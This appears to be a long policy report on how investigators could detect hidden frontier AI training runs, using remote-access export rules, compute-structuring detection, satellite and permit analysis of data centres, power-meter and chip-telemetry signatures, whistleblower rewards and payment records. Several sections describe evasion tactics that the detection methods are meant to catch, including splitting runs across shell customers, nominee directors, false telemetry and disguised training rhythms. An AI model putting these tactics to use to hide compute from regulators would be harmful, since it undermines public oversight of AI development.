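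The knowledge standard resembles one that industry had requested for a different rule. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Affiliates Rule Comment November 13* (2025) complained that ownership information was often "incomplete or unobtainable", so American companies were dropping harmless customers. It asked for a knowledge test in the Affiliates Rule that would protect any company that had made commercially reasonable checks and let it rely on them for 365 days. The protection seems reasonable if the checks are demanding. A year is too long for AI computing, because a customer could get a new owner the week after the check and finish a 100-day training run before the next one. A provider should at least repeat the check when a large customer's owner or source of funding changes.

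### Criticism of the rule

Some criticism concerns the government's legal authority. Gear Live argues that BIS regulates the movement of things and that a remote login is not a shipment. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access, but the Senate had not voted on it by the summer. The rule avoids much of this objection by requiring a licence for the chips. Its legal basis is weaker for services that began before November, when the chips had already left the United States and BIS's own opinions allowed the rental. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about those earlier arrangements contestable. Companies can submit comments until 19 January 2027, and the law firm suggests addressing the threshold and the method of adding up computing power.

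BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. This matters mainly because BIS now has to interpret and enforce someone else's text.

The commercial damage is easier to observe. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that customers and providers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule came out (summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), the SemiAnalysis article behind that summary, describes reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks put loans for related projects on hold. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips.

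Some of that business may resume once BIS grants licences, so the final loss could be much smaller. The rule is also milder than the ban that Egan and Heim opposed, because it exempts small customers and allows licences for large ones. But if the reports are right, companies are treating a licence requirement as a ban, at least for now. BIS could limit the harm by deciding the first applications quickly and publishing its reasons.

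Pushing Chinese customers out of foreign clouds also makes investigators' work harder. A provider in Malaysia can count the chip-hours its tenant uses and answer questions about them. If the tenant moves to smuggled chips in China, there may be no one outside the country who can do either.

China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The threat is credible because a bargain has already suspended the Affiliates Rule, so providers that build expensive customer checks for the remote-access rule can't be sure that rule will last.

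The most surprising gap is inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may lawfully build a data centre there and use it from abroad. The chips need no export licence, and because the 2024 proposal remains unfinished, American cloud providers have no general duty to verify their customers. A provider in Dubai now has to investigate Hazel's owners, but one in Texas could rent Hazel the same chips with much less legal reason to investigate. Reviving the identity checks for large customers of American clouds would be sensible, whatever happens to the export rule.

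### Splitting one job among many customers

In compute structuring, a developer divides or disguises a training run so that no part of it reaches the level at which a provider must act. Bank regulators use the term "structuring" for a similar practice, in which some customers split a large cash deposit into smaller ones because American banks must report cash deposits above $10,000.

Suppose Juniper gives up on Hazel and forms ten companies, each renting 400 H100s from a different provider for two years. Each provider sees a customer with 6.3 million TPP, about half the limit in the remote-access rule. Each customer performs about 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which California's and New York's duties begin. Together they have the 4,000 chips that Hazel wanted. A developer could also divide the run over time, with one customer continuing from where another stopped, or describe part of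 it as some other kind of work.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, examine the forms structuring could take. They derive a detection method from what they consider realistic assumptions about cloud providers' capabilities and analyse how it would perform against a range of evasion strategies. They find that it detects these strategies efficiently and conclude that detection is probably feasible and practical. They also discuss future changes in AI computing that could defeat the method, and ways to adapt it.

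This result is encouraging, but it depends on providers keeping detailed and accurate records. A large cloud company measures its customers' use in detail because it bills them for it. A small firm that leases whole servers to a single tenant may record little beyond the monthly payment, so a developer who wants to hide would choose the small firm. A provider that secretly works for the developer is worse, because it can falsify its records.

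Even an honest provider with excellent records sees only its own customers. Juniper's ten companies would look ordinary to all ten providers, so someone has to combine the providers' data. Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that a threshold would need cooperation among providers and with the government. They also asked the government to explain what providers may share under antitrust law, because competitors can break that law by exchanging customer lists.

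It would be safer for providers to report to a government office than to one another. The office would need to know who owns each customer, where its money comes from, what type of chips it rents, how many, and when. It could then add up the chips linked to each owner or funder, and Juniper's name would appear ten times. The office's database would be at least as sensitive as the independent list of machines described earlier.

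The reporting level would have to be well below the size of the run. If providers reported only customers above 10^26 FLOP, none of Juniper's companies would appear in the reports. If the level were 10^24 FLOP, all ten would appear, and Juniper would need more than 100 companies to stay below it. But a customer with 100 H100s reaches 10^24 FLOP in about ten months, so the office would also receive reports on many ordinary businesses.

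Combined data would also produce false alarms. Ten start-ups with the same venture investor may share a funder, a law firm and even a director, and may all rent chips in the same month. Juniper could, for its part, avoid detection by hiring ten nominees and lending through ten intermediaries, which would leave little to match except the dates and the type of chip. The office would then need technical evidence that the ten customers were working on one model.

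### When the chips are in many places

Splitting a training run across providers used to be limited by the chips' need to exchange huge amounts of data, which works best in one building. That limit is weakening. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a simulation based on published experiments to examine training across many small, separate clusters. It finds that a well-funded developer could train large models this way, although efficiency falls as the number of sites grows.

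The finding extrapolates beyond the scale of those experiments, and nobody has documented a hidden frontier project of this kind. Concentrating the chips is still cheaper, so most developers will do that. But spreading them out could defeat a customer check, because each small cluster can have its own provider, tenant and lender. The linked-data-centre test may not help much, since it fits an operator that connects its own sites better than a customer that connects machines rented from unrelated companies.

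Rahman recommends that governments register every cluster above a set amount of computing power or memory. Memory matters because a limit on speed alone can miss slower hardware that can still hold a large model. Rahman also recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting and encouraging whistleblowers, because even a strict register will miss clusters that nobody declares.

Investigators could use a register of clusters, like the optional chip record in the Chip Security Act, to find out whom to question. The register would be expensive to run, because a size threshold low enough to cover small clusters would also cover universities, hospitals and ordinary companies. It would name the clusters' operators, who may be honest. For each rented cluster, an official would still have to ask the operator who its tenants were, and then find out who was paying them.

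## Finding the data centre and the training run

Outsiders can look for undeclared clusters without anyone's cooperation, because a large AI data centre needs power, gives off heat and usually requires permits. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the chips in a building are training a model.

### How outsiders find a site

Searches usually start from a news report or a rumour. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group maps AI data centres, also lists company announcements, social media posts and other databases as starting points. In one case the researchers had read only that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

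Searching everywhere with satellite images would be expensive and might not work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives prices of roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre for commercial images, so a single set covering Texas would cost about $10 million at the lowest price. A government could afford that, but the Federation doubts that analysts could reliably identify even very large data centres without a rough location, because the buildings can look too generic.

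Once analysts have a candidate building, they look for cooling units with fans on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators beside the building, and a substation nearby. This combination distinguishes an AI data centre from most factories and warehouses. A warehouse of the same size typically has trucks and loading bays along its edges. In China the substation is often inside a building, with only the cables visible.

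Permit applications can contain details that images don't show. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. It may also include blueprints and the facility's address and owner. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but Epoch AI warns that the largest AI sites increasingly install much less.

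A search for "data center" in these records will miss some projects. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) quotes the head of a Minnesota environmental group who says that cities' review documents often avoid the term. Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* reports that the city of Menomonie rewrote an ordinance to include data centres under "warehousing" more than a year before it announced one.

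Grid records can reveal a project's size before anyone knows who is behind it. In July 2025, according to Kainz, a Kentucky power cooperative's records described an unnamed new customer that wanted grid upgrades for a "2.2 gigawatt data center load" by 2031. Access to such records is uneven. Wisconsin's utility regulator released a 1,300-megawatt figure for a data centre in Port Washington but withheld the figure for one in Beaver Dam as a trade secret (The Daily Reporter, 2025). The Beaver Dam figure, up to 220 megawatts, became public the following March in newly unredacted parts of a utility contract (WisBusiness, *New details revealed for Meta’s Beaver Dam data center*).

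Images are especially useful for checking what companies say and file. By April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, but the permit xAI obtained that July covered only 15. In the United Arab Emirates, the data-centre builder Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete. The Federation found that an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations.

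### From fans to chips

Epoch AI estimates a site's computing capacity from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat.

1. **Identify the equipment.** Air-cooled chillers and cooling towers need different models.
2. **Count and measure it.** Images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better show how many fans each unit has. Analysts also measure the fans' diameter and the unit's floor area.
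3. **Estimate the cooling capacity.** Epoch AI fitted its model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
4. **Convert cooling to computing power.** Some of the heat comes from lights and power supplies, so the analysts divide the total cooling capacity by an overhead factor. They then multiply the result by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, or 1.4 for most others, to get the power needed by the whole site.
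5. **Convert power to chips.** They divide the computing power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network.

Suppose an image shows 30 chillers and the model gives 1.7 megawatts of cooling for each, or 51 megawatts in total. With an assumed overhead factor of 1.2, the computing equipment uses 42.5 megawatts and the whole site about 60. At the 1,453 watts per H100 used earlier, the building could hold about 29,000 chips, enough to complete the 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days.

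| Assumption | Chips | Time for 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling estimate is right, H100s | about 29,000 | 100 days |
| True cooling capacity is half the estimate, H100s | about 14,600 | 200 days |
| True cooling capacity is twice the estimate, H100s | about 58,500 | 50 days |
| Cooling estimate is right, GB200s | about 20,300 | 57 days |

The second and third rows reflect Epoch AI's stated error of up to a factor of two in either direction, which depends on how hard the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. At one Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. In cases with less direct evidence, the model's estimates were 77 to 118 percent of the reference value, and Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor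 of 1.4. But Epoch AI tuned the model partly on those reference values, so the model may do worse on an unfamiliar design. Misidentifying the equipment can also cause a large error. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, it got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for one building.

The last row of the table is a bigger problem for someone investigating a front. Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from what the site's owner is known to have bought. This is reasonable for Google, which uses its own chips, but it doesn't help if the owner is an unknown company. The investigator then has to guess, and a wrong guess here changes the estimated training time by almost as much as a factor-of-two error in cooling.

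Independent sources can narrow the range of estimates for a data centre's power. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates, from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

#### How much of the world's computing is on the map?

Epoch AI covers nearly 100 sites, mostly in the United States. It estimates that they held 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The figure was about 15 percent a year earlier, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

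Epoch AI calculates its coverage figure by comparing the chips at known sites with the chips manufacturers have sold. Most of the unmapped chips are probably in ordinary data centres that nobody has studied yet. Still, if 54 percent of the 13 million H100-equivalents Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 were unmapped, that would be about 7 million, enough for some 240 clusters the size of the example cluster.

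The 60-megawatt site in the example is also small enough to miss. Epoch AI says its coverage is weaker below 100 megawatts, and the Federation's guide is mainly about sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Smaller sites can fit into existing office or industrial buildings. A developer that converts a factory avoids the land clearing that revealed Amazon's Mississippi site, and the factory may already have a substation. Some purpose-built sites are also hard to identify. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips.

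In a shared building, the cooling equipment indicates only the combined capacity of all the tenants. If a developer rents a tenth of the building, counting fans won't reveal its presence or its share. An underground site hides the building and the chips, but it still needs power lines and a way to release heat. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. The Federation suggests testing this on working sites with a satellite launched in March 2026, which has a thermal resolution of up to 3.5 metres. That should be fine enough to detect a warm building, but perhaps not to identify the source of the heat.

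### Lawful projects with unfamiliar names

*Project Pumpkin 2A* (2026), a filing published by the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, registers a $400 million data-centre building in a rural county. It gives the address, the floor area and a completion date in December 2027. The owner is IP Meitner Land LLC, a name most readers would not recognise.

Names like this are common. Kainz reviewed more than 30 data-centre proposals in 14 states for NBC News and found that in most of them, local officials had signed confidentiality agreements and worked with apparent shell companies. Another study found confidentiality agreements in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centres. Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026) explains that anonymity can get developers better deals on land and subsidies, and lets them make locations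 compete with each other. The project company may also apply for the permits. Quartz (2026) reports that in Arkansas, a company called Willowbend Capital filed permit applications on Google's behalf without mentioning Google.

#### Beaver Dam, Wisconsin: a source

In December 2023 the city's development corporation signed a confidentiality agreement with Balloonist LLC that barred the corporation from disclosing even that the project existed. The city council later approved a deal with a second unknown company, Degas LLC, and 14 months passed before officials announced a "potential data center project".

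Bloomberg reporters then saw documents in which the state had promised incentives to a company using an alias. One person familiar with the matter told them the company was Meta, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Plans Nearly $1 Billion Data Center Project in Wisconsin* (2025). Meta (2025) confirmed this in November 2025, almost two years after the confidentiality agreement.

#### Piqua, Ohio: a filing in another state

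J5 LLC, a Delaware company, proposed a data centre in Piqua and had the city sign a confidentiality agreement. Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* traced J5 to Meta through an annual filing in Nevada, which listed an address at Meta's headquarters. The manager named in the filing was a corporate lawyer at Facebook, as Meta was then called. Meta did not respond to Hunterbrook's questions, but the address and the manager are both direct links to Meta, and together they make a strong case that it was behind the project.

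Hunterbrook's other clue is weaker. An employee of the agent that handles J5's paperwork is listed as an officer of J5 and 77 other companies. Six of the 78 have links to data-centre projects, and four of those six are confirmed Meta companies. The other two are J5 and Hatchbo. Hatchbo has agreed to rent 500 megawatts of power equipment, but nobody has confirmed whom it represents. The shared officer is a reason to investigate Hatchbo, but isn't enough to attribute it to Meta.

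#### Tucson, Arizona: a mistaken release

In July 2025 Arizona Luminaria reported on a 2023 county memo that named Amazon Web Services as the company behind Project Blue, a large proposed data centre. County officials said they had released the memo by mistake, according to the Arizona Daily Star. Arizona Luminaria's *Pima County NDA confirms Amazon is behind Project Blue data center* (2025) found further proof in the confidentiality agreement, in which the county had promised to keep Amazon's role secret for up to five years.

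The identification soon went out of date. That August, Amazon said it had no agreements in place in Tucson, according to KGUN 9. The Arizona Daily Star later cited sources who said Amazon had left and the developer was negotiating with Meta. An investigator who relied on the 2023 memo would have named the wrong company.

#### What is an unfamiliar name worth?

If 60 percent of lawful projects and all concealed ones use an unfamiliar name, finding such a name multiplies the odds of concealment by 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. If one large site in 1,000 hid a frontier project, the name would raise the chance to about one in 600, which is hardly a reason to investigate on its own.

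A developer's anonymity is more suspicious if it continues after the site opens, because by then the developer has its land and subsidies and the usual reasons for anonymity are weaker. An unfamiliar company name would also be more suspicious if fewer lawful developers used one. Bisnow reports that Microsoft has promised to stop using confidentiality agreements with local communities, but that Google, Amazon and Meta declined to do the same.

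As with rented chips, a data centre's named owner may not be the AI developer that uses it. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80 percent of Meta's Hyperion site, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025). Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the power, chips and cost of one of Google's own sites but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative".

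### Is the site training a model?

Ordinary power monitoring can show that a site has a large computing load, but Ansari points out that it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. In tests, newer methods can distinguish training from inference, but they require more access.

| Method | Access needed | What it can show | What it leaves open |
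|---|---|---|---|
| Images, permits and grid records | None | Location and rough capacity | What the chips are doing |
| Fast power meter | A trusted meter at the site | A rhythm typical of training | Which model, and how large a run |
| Readings from the chips | The machines, with protection against false readings | Which chips appear to be training | What the model is for |

#### The rhythm of training

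When thousands of chips train one model, they all compute for a moment, then exchange results before starting the next step. Their power use drops by about 30 percent during the exchange, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. Chips that answer users' requests have no shared rhythm, because requests arrive at irregular times and the servers constantly regroup them.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) develops a way to find this rhythm in a whole facility's power supply. The main difficulty is that the rhythm drifts, so a test that looks for one fixed frequency will lose the signal. It drifts because every chip has to wait for the slowest one, and a single overheating chip can slow the entire run.

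The method divides a five-minute power recording into 36 overlapping 16-second pieces. In each piece, it measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, relative to the variation at a typical frequency in that piece. It then uses a technique from sonar to find the highest-scoring path of frequencies through the pieces. A path gains points for staying on strong frequencies and loses one point for every 0.0625 cycles per second it moves between pieces. If the path's average score is higher than 99 percent of recordings without a large training run would produce, the method classifies the recording as training.

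In simulation, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs at a 1 percent false-alarm rate if the operator was not trying to hide them. When the rhythm drifted moderately, the better of two simpler tests detected only 23 percent.

The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When the simulated meter averaged over a full second, detection fell to about a third, because the averaging removed most of the one-second cycle. Electricity bills therefore can't be used for this, and someone has to install a suitable meter and protect it from tampering. The meter also has to sit between the chips and any equipment that smooths the site's power use, which operators may install for the sake of the grid.

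A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the recordings into a single decision about each run, with a target false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. This test caught at least 87 percent of disguised runs within a day, even with the strongest disguise they tried. In a small experiment, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93 percent more computation. If the same increase applied at full scale, the 100-day run would take more than six months.

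All the power recordings are simulated. The training model draws on published measurements, but the authors built the inference model and have not checked it against real recordings. The 96 percent figure therefore suggests that the idea is promising, but a trial at a working data centre could produce a much worse one. Some innocent work, including large batches of inference, has a similar rhythm, and so do the power controls on some chips. Investigators would notice this problem if alarms continued while the operator was demonstrably running something other than training.

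The method would be most useful at a site whose operator says it only serves finished models. At a company that trains models openly, the meter would detect training every day but would not show whether any of the runs was undeclared.

#### Readings from inside the machines

Nvidia chips already report measurements such as power use, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine of these measurements, taken once a second, to train a program that recognises AI training. The measurements contain none of the customer's code or data, so a cloud provider could use them without seeing trade secrets.

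One reason to expect this to work is that training on a given amount of text uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount. Both run the text through the model, but training also involves calculating how to adjust the model, which takes about twice as much computation as the first step.

Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The program was right 98.2 percent of the time and mistook about 3 percent of the non-training samples for training. Its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised cases.

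The evidence comes from real hardware, an advantage over the power-meter study, but it is small in scale. The dataset covers about 117 chip-hours, whereas the 10^26 FLOP run needs about 70 million, and no test used more than eight chips at once. In these tests, training on several chips was easier to detect than training on one, which is encouraging for larger systems.

The results also assume that the readings are genuine. An honest cloud provider can ensure this because it controls the machines its customers use. It could use the program to check a customer that claims to be running only inference, and reliable results from each provider would help investigators find work split among several of them. If the operator is the suspect, it could send false readings. Rahman and Tajdari say that regulators would then need chips that protect the readings from tampering, a secure way to transmit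 them, and proof that nobody had altered the monitoring software.

Detecting training would not disprove a customer's claim to the remote-access rule's exemption for recommender systems, because companies train those too. It also would not identify the customer's backer. Elm, the invented provider in Dubai, could learn from the program that Hazel was training a model, but not that Juniper was paying for it.

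## Using insiders and payments, and weighing all the evidence

An investigator needs an insider or a payment record to connect Hazel, the invented company that rents Elm's chips, to its backer Juniper. Some of Hazel's staff probably know whom they really work for, and Hazel's bank can see who sends the money. Neither is likely to volunteer this, so investigators usually need other evidence first to justify asking.

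### What insiders know

Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors in OpenAI's technical paper on GPT-4, 529 in Meta's on Llama 3 and 1,254 in Google's on Gemini. These lists probably leave out many people who could also report a violation, such as those who built and maintain the data centres. Most insiders see only part of a project.

| Insider | Likely to know | May not know |
|---|---|---|
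| Training engineer | Number of chips, size of the run, quality of the model | Who ultimately owns the company |
| Payroll or finance clerk | Who sends the money | What the chips are doing |
| Electrician or cooling contractor | Address and power capacity | Who the tenant is |
| Server supplier's repair staff | Number and type of machines | Who logs in to them |
| Nominee director | Who gives the instructions | Anything technical |

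An engineer and a payroll clerk could together identify both the training run and its backer, though neither could do so alone.

Suppose, for illustration, that each insider has a 1 percent chance of reporting the project. If insiders act independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 94 percent with 287 insiders and 18 percent with 20. In practice they don't act independently, because they share an employer and may share loyalties or a fear of the police. A developer can also choose a small, well-vetted group and watch it closely. Baker and colleagues expect that automating AI research will reduce the number of people involved, although someone still has to build the data centre and keep it running.

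### Rewards and protections

The protection an insider gets depends on what they report. California's SB 53 mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a payroll clerk who discovers a hidden owner may not qualify. Since November 2025, the European Commission has run a confidential channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act, but it doesn't pay for tips.

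The US Treasury has a reward programme for reports of money laundering and sanctions violations. Congress created it in 2020, and FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports, proposed detailed rules on 1 April 2026. Awards would be 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected when these exceed $1 million, according to the law firm Orrick's *What Companies Need to Know About FinCEN's Proposed Whistleblower Program* (2026). BIS has encouraged people to report export violations to this programme, but *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that informants do not earn a reward for a BIS penalty unless the Treasury or the Justice Department also acts.

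#### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, as passed by the Senate on 20 May 2026, would give BIS its own reward programme, with awards of 10 to 30 percent of the fine that BIS collects. Foreigners could claim awards, which matters because most diversion happens abroad. Informants could report anonymously, through a lawyer if they wished, but might have to reveal their identity to be paid. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. Employers could not punish an informant for a truthful report, and an employee who lost a job over one could sue for reinstatement and double the lost pay.

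Outsiders can also be informants. The bill rewards information from a person's own "analysis", so a researcher who matched customs records to a shell company might qualify. The informant must be an individual, however, so TechInsights could not have claimed a reward as a company for finding TSMC's silicon in a Huawei processor. IAPS estimates that an eligible informant could have earned up to $300 million for this discovery if TSMC had paid a $1 billion fine.

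BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of a transaction, so a reseller that diverted $100 million of servers could owe $200 million, and the informant could receive $20 million to $60 million. Most rewards would be far smaller. If the reseller is a Malaysian shell with $1 million left in an American account, the reward would be $100,000 to $300,000. IAPS puts the median annual total of export penalties since fiscal year 2011 at $29 million, so even if every penalty in such a year had come from a tip, informants would have shared less than $9 million. Rewards are also discretionary, since under the bill BIS "may" pay one.

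The bill places the tightest restrictions on the people who know most, compliance staff and internal auditors. It generally bars them from receiving awards for what they learn in those roles. They become eligible if they first report the problem inside the company and then wait 120 days, by which time a 100-day training run would be over. Two exceptions remove the wait, one of which applies if the employee reasonably believes that the company is obstructing an investigation.

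The bill's sponsors modelled it on the reward programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. According to IAPS, that programme has helped generate over $6 billion in penalties over the past decade and has received reports from more than 130 countries. The comparison is favourable because the SEC mostly deals with companies that have money in the United States. There is also some direct evidence that tips work in cases involving chips. IAPS reports that an anonymous tip led Singapore to arrest three people in March 2025 in a case involving $390 million of AI servers.

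The bill covers only export violations, which is a serious gap for detecting concealed AI development. If Birch, the invented developer, trains an undeclared model in New York on lawfully bought chips, its engineers cannot earn a reward under the bill for reporting it.

The bill is not yet law. FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* page shows that a House committee approved a similar version by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026. The last action listed on Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* page is from 21 May, the day after the Senate vote. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that lawmakers had moved to add three measures to the annual defence bill, apparently not including the reward programme. The bill will lapse in January, when this Congress ends, unless it passes on its own or as part of the defence bill.

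### Following the money

An American bank must send FinCEN a suspicious activity report if it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves criminal money, evades reporting rules or has no apparent lawful purpose. Software usually flags the transaction, and a bank employee then looks at the customer's history and decides whether there is an innocent explanation. If there isn't one, the bank normally has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The report goes into a database that investigators can search, and the bank must not tell the customer about the report.

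Banks filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year, or more than 12,000 a day, so a report about a hidden AI developer could easily go unread. BIS and FinCEN have tried to help by telling banks what export evasion looks like and giving them a code to put in relevant reports. The database would probably help most when an investigator already has a company's name and can search for it.

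Hazel's account would look odd to its bank. Renting 4,000 chips for two years would cost between $4.4 million and $7.3 million a month. The bank would see money arrive from Juniper and leave for Elm soon afterwards, while Hazel paid hardly any salaries despite claiming to be training an AI model. A New York bank that only passed on the dollars would normally have the names of the sender and recipient, but not the loan agreement. It would have no record at all if Juniper paid in another currency through banks elsewhere.

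To report a payment, a bank also has to suspect a crime or find no lawful purpose for it. If Juniper were a Canadian company lending openly to Hazel, the bank would have no reason to report the loan, even if Juniper were secretly commissioning the model.

#### The transfers in the Janford case

The Department of Justice alleges that the Janford defendants received $3.89 million from China by wire transfer. The transfers connect a company that called itself a realtor to foreign money, a link its purchase orders would not have shown. Because of the transfers, all four defendants also face a charge of conspiracy to launder money, and two face 16 further money-laundering counts between them, each with a maximum of 20 years in prison. American law can treat sending money into the country to promote smuggling as laundering, even if the sender earned it honestly.

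The department did not say whether a bank's report began the investigation or agents found the transfers later. The case therefore shows that payments can help prove a scheme, but it is weak evidence that banks can discover one. The sum was also less than half a percent of the $1 billion a frontier cluster would cost.

### Unnamed models and false accounts

A hidden developer may eventually release its model under another name. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), researchers can compare them with the weights of known models and may be able to tell whether one model was derived from another. If it only offers the model online, researchers have to rely on weaker clues, such as how the model splits text into pieces, the format of its error messages, the phrases it uses most often and the cutoff date of its knowledge.

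These clues pointed to the wrong company in March 2026. A powerful model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, without its maker's name. Reuters reported speculation that it came from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Its stated training cutoff, May 2025, matched that of DeepSeek's chatbot. About a week after the model appeared, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi said Hunter Alpha was an early version of its MiMo-V2-Pro. The head of Xiaomi's team had previously worked at DeepSeek, which may explain some of the resemblance.

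Xiaomi's admission is good evidence because the company released the finished model under its own name. Without the admission, outsiders could only have guessed who made the model, though OpenRouter presumably knew who had supplied it. An investigator would do better to ask the platform for its account and payment records than to study the model's style. A model's answer about who made it is especially unreliable, since models trained on another company's outputs sometimes give that company's name.

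False accounts can also expose a developer. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models as training data for their own models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts could have looked ordinary individually.

Anthropic said it linked them through internet addresses, technical details of the requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other companies. In Moonshot's case, it said details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also said MiniMax's accounts switched to a new Claude model within a day of its release. The staff match is the stronger clue if it is right, because many customers try a new model on its first day.

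Anthropic expressed high confidence in these attributions, but outsiders can't check them without its logs, and it competes with the companies it accused. Some of the accounts also ran through commercial proxy services, which resell access and can mix several customers' traffic. Even a correct attribution would show only who collected the data, not where the developer's chips are.

### Six layers of verification

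Baker and colleagues combine technical monitoring with insiders and intelligence in a plan for verifying compliance with international AI agreements. The plan has six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone once fully built.

| Layer | How it would work | Without the developer's cooperation? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they run | No | Features exist, but are probably not secure enough |
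| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips | No | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power and other physical signals, and trusted computers check the developer's account | No | Could be fitted to existing chips, but the analysis is unfinished |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Partly | Ready to set up |
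| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | No | Usable at short notice |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Possibly | Already in use, but effectiveness unclear |

Whistleblower programmes depend partly on the developer's cooperation because some of their most useful features require access to its staff. For example, if inspectors regularly met every employee in private, whistleblowers could speak without drawing attention by asking for a meeting. Any government can offer a reward, but it can't arrange these meetings if the company refuses.

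The technical layers need much more work. Baker and colleagues think the security features in current chips may have flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Sensors outside the chips partly avoid this problem, but they have to infer what a chip is doing, so a developer could hide a small amount of work within their margin of error.

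In this plan, most of the methods available to an outside investigator are supplements rather than layers. Baker and colleagues put satellite images, public records and financial audits in this group because a determined developer can get round them. Their classification seems right, but getting round one method may expose a developer to another. In their example, a developer puts its data centre underwater to avoid satellites, but then has to hire one of the few companies that can build it, whose staff might talk.

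### Putting a number on the suspicion

Investigators rarely get one decisive clue, so they have to combine several weak ones. In the following example, the detection and false-alarm rates come from the simulated power-meter study, and the other figures are invented. Suppose there are 40,000 sites and one in 400 hides a developer, which makes 100 hidden projects and 39,900 ordinary sites.

A shell owner barely changes the odds that a project is concealed. The earlier factor of 1.7 assumed that every hidden developer used an unfamiliar company name. If 66 percent do, compared with 60 percent of lawful projects, the odds rise by a factor of only 66 ÷ 60 = 1.1. An end user that nobody can verify is stronger evidence, raising the odds tenfold if half of hidden projects have one, compared with 5 percent of ordinary sites. A power signal that appears at 96 percent of hidden projects and 1 percent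 of ordinary sites multiplies the odds by 96.

| Evidence so far | Hidden projects left | Ordinary sites left | Chance that a site is hiding a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 39,900 | 0.25% |
| Shell owner | 66 | 23,940 | 0.3% |
| Unverifiable end user as well | 33 | 1,197 | 2.7% |
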